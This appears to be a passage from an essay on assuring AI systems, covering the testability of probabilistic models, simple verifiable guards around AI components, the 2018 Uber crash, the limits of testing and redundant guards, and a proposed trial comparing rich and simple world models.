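Probabilities are harder to check than equations. One measurement can show that a ball did not move as the model predicts, but seeing a switch stick once does not refute the claim that it sticks once in a hundred uses. If a model assigns a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, the first clear evidence against that number may be the catastrophe itself. Adding probabilities to a modelling language therefore lets engineers state claims that a monitor can barely test.

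### Relying less on complex models

Some experts on critical systems prefer to depend on world models as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

A world model can be divided into a local model, which records where things are now, and a domain model, which describes how they move and interact. People can write the domain model for a self-driving car's guard using ordinary physics. But the guard usually needs machine learning to find other road users, and a safety check against a faulty local model doesn't show that the car is safe.

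In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona fatally struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A better differential equation for her motion would not have prevented her death, because the software did not consistently identify what she was.

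Keeping a drone inside a fixed block of airspace is a much easier case, because a conventional navigation system can measure its position and a conventional override can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest designing tasks to make such guards possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track so that its guard doesn't need sophisticated perception of other traffic. Engineers can sometimes simplify the environment instead of making the formal language more expressive, though a bus with its own track can serve fewer streets.

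The same report also contains support for richer models. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that many disasters happen even though the components work as specified, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They also consider assumptions about the environment among the most error-prone parts of engineering. A simple guard can protect only against hazards that somebody has identified, and engineers may need a much broader model than the guard uses to identify them.

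Proof still matters in this approach because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. If engineers were already 95% confident, from analysing the design, that the system has no faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10n further hours without failure. But that 95% has to account for possible mistakes in both the world model and the proof.

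A second guard may help less than it seems to. If two guards each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to establish independence. Two guards that rely on the same world model are not independent, since a mistake in the model can defeat both.

### What studies of world models measure

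Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works and sorted the evidence by whether it measures the model's predictions, the plans based on them, the resulting behaviour, or safety over sustained operation. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the next. A model may predict most of a scene accurately but lose track of an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, so that the planner routes the vehicle into it. They found few studies that follow a prediction all the way to its consequences.

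It also proposes judging an error in a model by whether it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. Modellers could use the same test to decide when extra detail is worth having. For the gas supplier, pressure is worth modelling because it changes the decision about how full to keep the tank. However, the review covers learned models, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a richer formal language leads to better guarantees.

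Zou raises the problem that the simulator, runtime monitor and safety case for one vehicle may rest on different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. Accuracy alone would not solve this. A language expressive enough for all three could make the conflicts easier to find, even if it did not improve any single prediction.

### Testing whether richer models help

The ACAS X comparison is some evidence that a second model helps, because a more accurate description of motion exposed bad advice and led to a design change. But it compared a table with a theorem, and real flights may differ from both.

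The two-team test from the previous section would provide better evidence if the organisers also compared both models with the same real system, such as a supplier's gas deliveries. Before the trial, each team would publish the claims it had proved, such as how low a tank can get and how often its valve can open. Observers would then count how many claims turned out false and how often the system did something the model did not allow.

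The organisers would also have to record how useful the claims were, since a model that allows every outcome is never wrong. The rich language would have improved the guarantees if its claims were true at least as often and let the supplier vent less gas or keep less in reserve. It would have made them worse if its extra parameters went out of date and more of its claims failed. The organisers could compare how well people can check the models by planting errors in both and counting how many the auditors find.

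Such a trial would need about 2,300 independent claims from each team to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of false claims from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Failures with a probability of one in a million would be too rare to count. The observers could instead track early warnings, which Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators. One of their examples is a car coming within a metre of a pedestrian, and the supplier's equivalent might be a tank falling to its last three units.
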